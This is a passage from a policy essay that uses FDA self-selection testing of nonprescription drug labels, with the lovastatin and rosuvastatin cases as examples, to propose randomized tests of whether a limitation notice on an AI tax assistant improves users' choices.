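Intermediaries also have their own priorities, and a hospital may choose a less accurate tool because it is cheaper or already works with its records. Even a well-chosen tool makes mistakes, so the clinician still has to decide whether to accept a particular alert. What the purchasing committee learned from the disclosure won't help her unless the hospital passes it on, for example by telling staff which patients the tool tends to miss.

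Researchers could test directly whether disclosure helps hospitals choose better tools. They could give purchasing committees the sales material for several sepsis alerts, and give a randomly chosen half of the committees the 31 attributes as well. They could then run each alert on the hospitals' own past patients to see which was the most accurate and whether the committees with the attributes had chosen more accurate alerts.

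## Drug labels tested on whether people choose correctly

US drug companies already test whether people choose correctly after reading a plain-language label. Before a company may sell a drug without a prescription, the FDA can ask for evidence that shoppers can tell from the label whether the drug suits them. Federal rules require labels that ordinary people can understand, "including individuals of low comprehension", according to the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010).

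### Comprehension, self-selection and actual use

In a label comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about it, often about an invented person. One of the FDA's sample questions gives a boy's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons his mother should give him. In a self-selection study, people apply the label to their own health and decide whether the drug is right for them. In an actual-use study, people take the drug, and researchers record whether they follow the directions.

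A drug label that succeeds in one kind of study may fail in the next. The FDA warns that understanding a label does not predict behaviour, and its *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) adds that people who correctly decide to take a drug may still use it wrongly.

The company defines a correct decision before it enrols anyone. If people with diabetes must not take the drug, a participant with diabetes who decides to take it is wrong, whatever her reasons. There are four possible outcomes:

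| | The drug suits her | The drug does not suit her |
|---|---|---|
| She decides to take it | Correct | Wrongly attracted |
| She decides not to take it | Wrongly deterred | Correct |

The company also chooses its main measure in advance. It might count correct decisions among all participants, among those who decide to take the drug, or among those who should not take it. It can also list acceptable reasons for going against the label. For example, a 54-year-old may know that the minimum age is 55 but decide to take the drug because she turns 55 next month.

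Interviewers ask participants "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" before asking about their medical history, because the history questions could hint at the answer. They then ask participants to explain their answers, to catch lucky guesses. The FDA does not accept willingness to buy the drug as a substitute for this question, because people also consider the price or buy for someone else.

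Some participants must have low literacy, which researchers measure with a reading test because years of schooling are a poor guide to reading ability. The FDA wants these participants spread evenly across fourth- to eighth-grade reading levels, and it recommends writing the label at a fourth- or fifth-grade level. An interviewer can ask the questions aloud, so that someone who understands the label doesn't fail because they struggle to read the questionnaire.

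The pass mark depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The company must show that the true rate of correct answers is probably above the mark, which means the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be above it. Suppose the mark is 90 percent and 92 percent of participants answer correctly. With 500 participants, the interval starts at about 89.6 percent and the label fails, but with 1,000 it starts at about 90.3 percent and the label passes.

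### The attempts to sell lovastatin

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. Merck sought approval three times to sell the statin lovastatin without a prescription. The FDA rejected a 10-milligram dose in 2000 over its safety and effectiveness, and Merck then applied with a 20-milligram dose. This dose was for men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older who had moderately high cholesterol and other risk factors. To decide whether they qualified, shoppers had to know their cholesterol level and consider it together with their age and medical history.

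Merck observed 3,316 people in an actual-use study of lovastatin in 14 shopping malls. Mechcatie, in *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch*, reports that a third of those who used the drug did not know their level of LDL, the harmful type of cholesterol, at the first visit. Nearly 43 percent had too few risk factors. In 2005 the FDA's advisers agreed that the dose was safe and effective, but they voted 20 to 3 against over-the-counter sale, mainly because they doubted that people could choose correctly on their own. They also worried that women might take the drug while pregnant.

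Merck then rewrote the label and tested it on more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop. According to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*, about 72 percent correctly judged whether the drug was appropriate for them. Most of the correct decisions were refusals. Among the 662 people who saw one version of the label, 439 correctly declined the drug and 34 correctly accepted it.

The result looks much worse by another FDA measure. An FDA medical officer found that 75 percent of the people who decided to buy the drug were unsuitable for it, according to Wolfe's *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*. Wolfe was campaigning against approval, but the figure came from the FDA's own review. If most of the people in the group of 662 who accepted the drug were also unsuitable, a label that turned everyone away would have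 produced more correct decisions than Merck's did.

*The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports comprehension of about 90 percent or more for lovastatin's purpose, dosage and main safety warnings. People had more trouble combining the individual facts. FDA reviewers concluded that, however well Merck designed the label, it was hard to convey how to use cholesterol numbers and risk factors to decide whether to take the drug (summarised in FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing*, 2007).

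Lenient scoring could also make the label look more effective. In the FDA's preliminary review, 20 percent of participants correctly answered every question about whether they should take the drug, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication*. The figure rose to 50 percent when researchers included people who said they would ask a doctor about some of the questions before buying.

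The advisers voted 11 to 2 that the study did not show that people could choose appropriately, and they voted 10 to 2 against approval. The Tan Sheet's *Merck's Mevacor not approved* reports that the FDA refused the application in January 2008 and asked for a revised label and more data.

Supporters of approval compared nonprescription sales with existing care, which left many at-risk people untreated. Thomas Pickering, one of the two who voted in favour, thought the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Someone the label wrongly deterred would have been no worse off than before, and many of those it attracted would have benefited. The panel's majority was more concerned about high-risk people who might replace a doctor's care with a weak dose, and low-risk people who would take a drug they did not need.

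### A questionnaire in place of the label

AstraZeneca, which sells the statin rosuvastatin, funded tests of a web questionnaire for people considering the drug. The user enters her age, cholesterol, blood pressure, medicines and medical history, and the program combines them into an instruction to use the drug, not to use it or to ask a doctor. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* describes a 500-person study published in 2021. Clinicians checked each participant's medical details and completed the same questionnaire without seeing the participant's answers.

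| | Lovastatin label, 2007 | Rosuvastatin questionnaire, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 662 | 500 |
| Correctly accepted | 34 | 23 |
| Correctly turned away | 439 | 458 |
| Wrong outcomes | 189 | 19 |
| Correct overall | 71.5% | 96.2% |

The questionnaire did about as well among the 83 participants with limited literacy, at 96.4 percent. But a program that turned everyone away would have been right about 92 percent of the time, because so few participants were suitable. The 19 errors included three people whom the program wrongly accepted and 14 whom it wrongly turned away, which is many compared with the 23 it correctly accepted. Since the clinicians used the same program, the study could show only whether people entered their details correctly, not whether the program's rules were right.

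A later trial, TACTiC, let people buy and take the drug for six months. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* reports that 12,624 people completed the questionnaire and the program told 10,332 of them not to use the drug. Clinicians independently assessed 1,196 of the others and agreed with the program's initial result in 90.7 percent of cases. Participants' LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5 percent, and they took about 95 percent of their pills, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024).

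Nobody assessed the 10,332 people whom the program turned away, so the trial could not measure how many of them the program wrongly deterred. Only 4.1 percent of participants had limited literacy, compared with about 17 percent in the 2021 study, so the later result is less informative about those readers.

In December 2024 the FDA issued a rule that allows a company to require an extra step, such as a questionnaire, for nonprescription use of a drug when a label alone is not enough. The rule's effective date was delayed to May 27, 2025 (FDA, *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, 2025). By mid-2026 the FDA had approved no drug with such a step, according to its *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a page it has kept updated. No statin was on sale without a prescription in the United States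 either. The lead researcher, Steven Nissen, had expected the FDA to review the questionnaire soon after the trial, but GoodRx still said only that AstraZeneca "may seek" approval.

### A test for one AI disclosure

The same method could test a notice on an AI assistant that answers questions about income tax. The figures here are invented. Researchers first measure the assistant's accuracy on questions with known answers. It is right 92 percent of the time for people who lived in one state all year, but only 55 percent of the time for people who moved between states. People who use an official online guide instead find the right answer 75 percent of the time in both situations. The assistant is therefore the better choice for people who stayed in one state, and the guide is better for people who moved.

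The proposed notice reads, "Often wrong if you lived in more than one state this year." Researchers randomly assign participants to see this notice, a general warning or no notice. Drug studies usually have no comparison group, because the FDA wants to know whether enough people choose correctly for the drug to go on sale. The assistant is already on sale, so researchers need to find out whether the notice improves choices. The Form CRS experiment could not show whether its form improved choices, because everyone read a version of it.

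Half of each group should be people who moved, just as the FDA advises companies to recruit extra people who should not take a drug. Recruiters can identify them with a survey on many subjects, so that the question about moving does not stand out. Some participants should have low literacy. Each participant chooses the assistant or the guide for a question about her own tax situation, and earns a bonus if she gets the right answer. With 1,000 people in each group, the results might look like this:

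| | No notice | General warning | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed, chose the assistant (correct) | 400 | 325 | 390 |
| Stayed, chose the guide (wrongly deterred) | 100 | 175 | 110 |
| Moved, chose the assistant (wrongly attracted) | 300 | 225 | 240 |
| Moved, chose the guide (correct) | 200 | 275 | 260 |
| Suitable choices | 60% | 60% | 65% |

The general warning deters more people from using the assistant than the specific notice does, but it deters as many people who should use the assistant as people who shouldn't. Counting only how many people chose the assistant would make the general warning look like the stronger disclosure.

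Before the test, the regulator should decide how much the notice must increase suitable choices and how large a rise in wrongly deterred users to accept. A missed tax payment can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary visit to the guide takes a few minutes, so the regulator might accept some extra deterrence in this case. An assistant that tells people whether to go to hospital would need a different balance.

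The number of people needed in each group to detect a given change is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of suitable choices without and with the notice. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, the minimum chance the FDA recommends for self-selection studies. For a rise from 60 to 65 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 people per group. Wan and Lighthall had about 310 readers for each version of Form CRS. By the same formula, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 points.

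Counting the two errors separately requires more people, because only those who moved can be wrongly attracted. To detect a fall from 60 to 55 percent among them, each group would need about 3,060 people, about 1,530 of whom moved. A separate result for readers with low literacy would also require many more of them, about 350 per group to detect a 10-point change.

A comparison like this is the equivalent of a self-selection study. The equivalent of an actual-use study would follow people for several weeks to see whether those who moved still ask the assistant about state taxes and whether they check its answers.

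Researchers would have to repeat the test whenever a change to the assistant alters which choice is right. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy from 55 to 85 percent for people who moved. The assistant is now the right choice for everyone, but the old notice still directs people to the guide. If participants choose as they did before, 70 percent would choose correctly without the notice and 63 percent with it.

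The statin studies also suggest replacing the notice with a question. The assistant could ask whether the user lived in more than one state and send her to the guide if she did, so she would not have to notice the limit and apply it to herself. Researchers could test this in a fourth group, but they would need to follow up the people the assistant turned away, which TACTiC did not do for the people it turned away.

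### Objections

At the $5 per person that Wan and Lighthall paid, participants would cost about $14,700 for two groups of 1,470, or about $30,600 for two groups of 3,060. Writing realistic questions and checking the answers would probably cost more. A large developer could easily afford the test, but a small one might not be able to. Regulators could exempt products with few users, or pay for the test themselves where many products share the same weakness.

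AI companies update their models far more often than drug companies change a pill. Beshears and colleagues needed about six weeks to send the SEC preliminary results on its proposed fund summary, and an assistant could change in that time. But a developer can rerun the accuracy questions automatically after every update. It would need to recruit new participants only if the better option had changed for some users or if it wanted to reword the notice. If an update made the notice wrong, the developer could remove it immediately and test a replacement afterwards.

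A notice for a general assistant is harder to test than a drug label because people use the assistant for thousands of purposes, and a notice that works for tax questions may fail for questions about medication. The FDA has a smaller version of this problem with long labels, and asks companies to test only the messages that matter most for safe and effective use. A regulator could likewise start with a few subjects where errors are common and serious, and require each tested notice to appear only when a user raises its subject. Most uses would remain untested, and a good result for tax questions would not show that notices work for other subjects.

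People also disagree about what makes an assistant suitable. Some would accept lower accuracy for a faster answer, or avoid the assistant to keep their finances private. Researchers can ask participants to explain their choices and accept some of the reasons under rules set in advance, as the FDA does. They should report the results with and without these exceptions, because generous exceptions can let a failing notice pass. Developers that run their own tests would have an incentive to choose easy cases, so the regulator should approve the plan beforehand and be able to inspect each participant's answers. The FDA encourages drug companies to seek its advice on their plans, and recommends that they present each participant's data so that it can check any reasons they accepted.

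Critics could also point out that Americans still can't buy a statin without a prescription, more than 25 years after regulators first turned Merck down, even though advisers judged Merck's drug safe in 2005. A similar requirement could keep useful AI products off the market for years. That is a good reason to apply the test only to the notice. The assistant would stay on sale while researchers tested the wording, and a notice that failed would not become compulsory.
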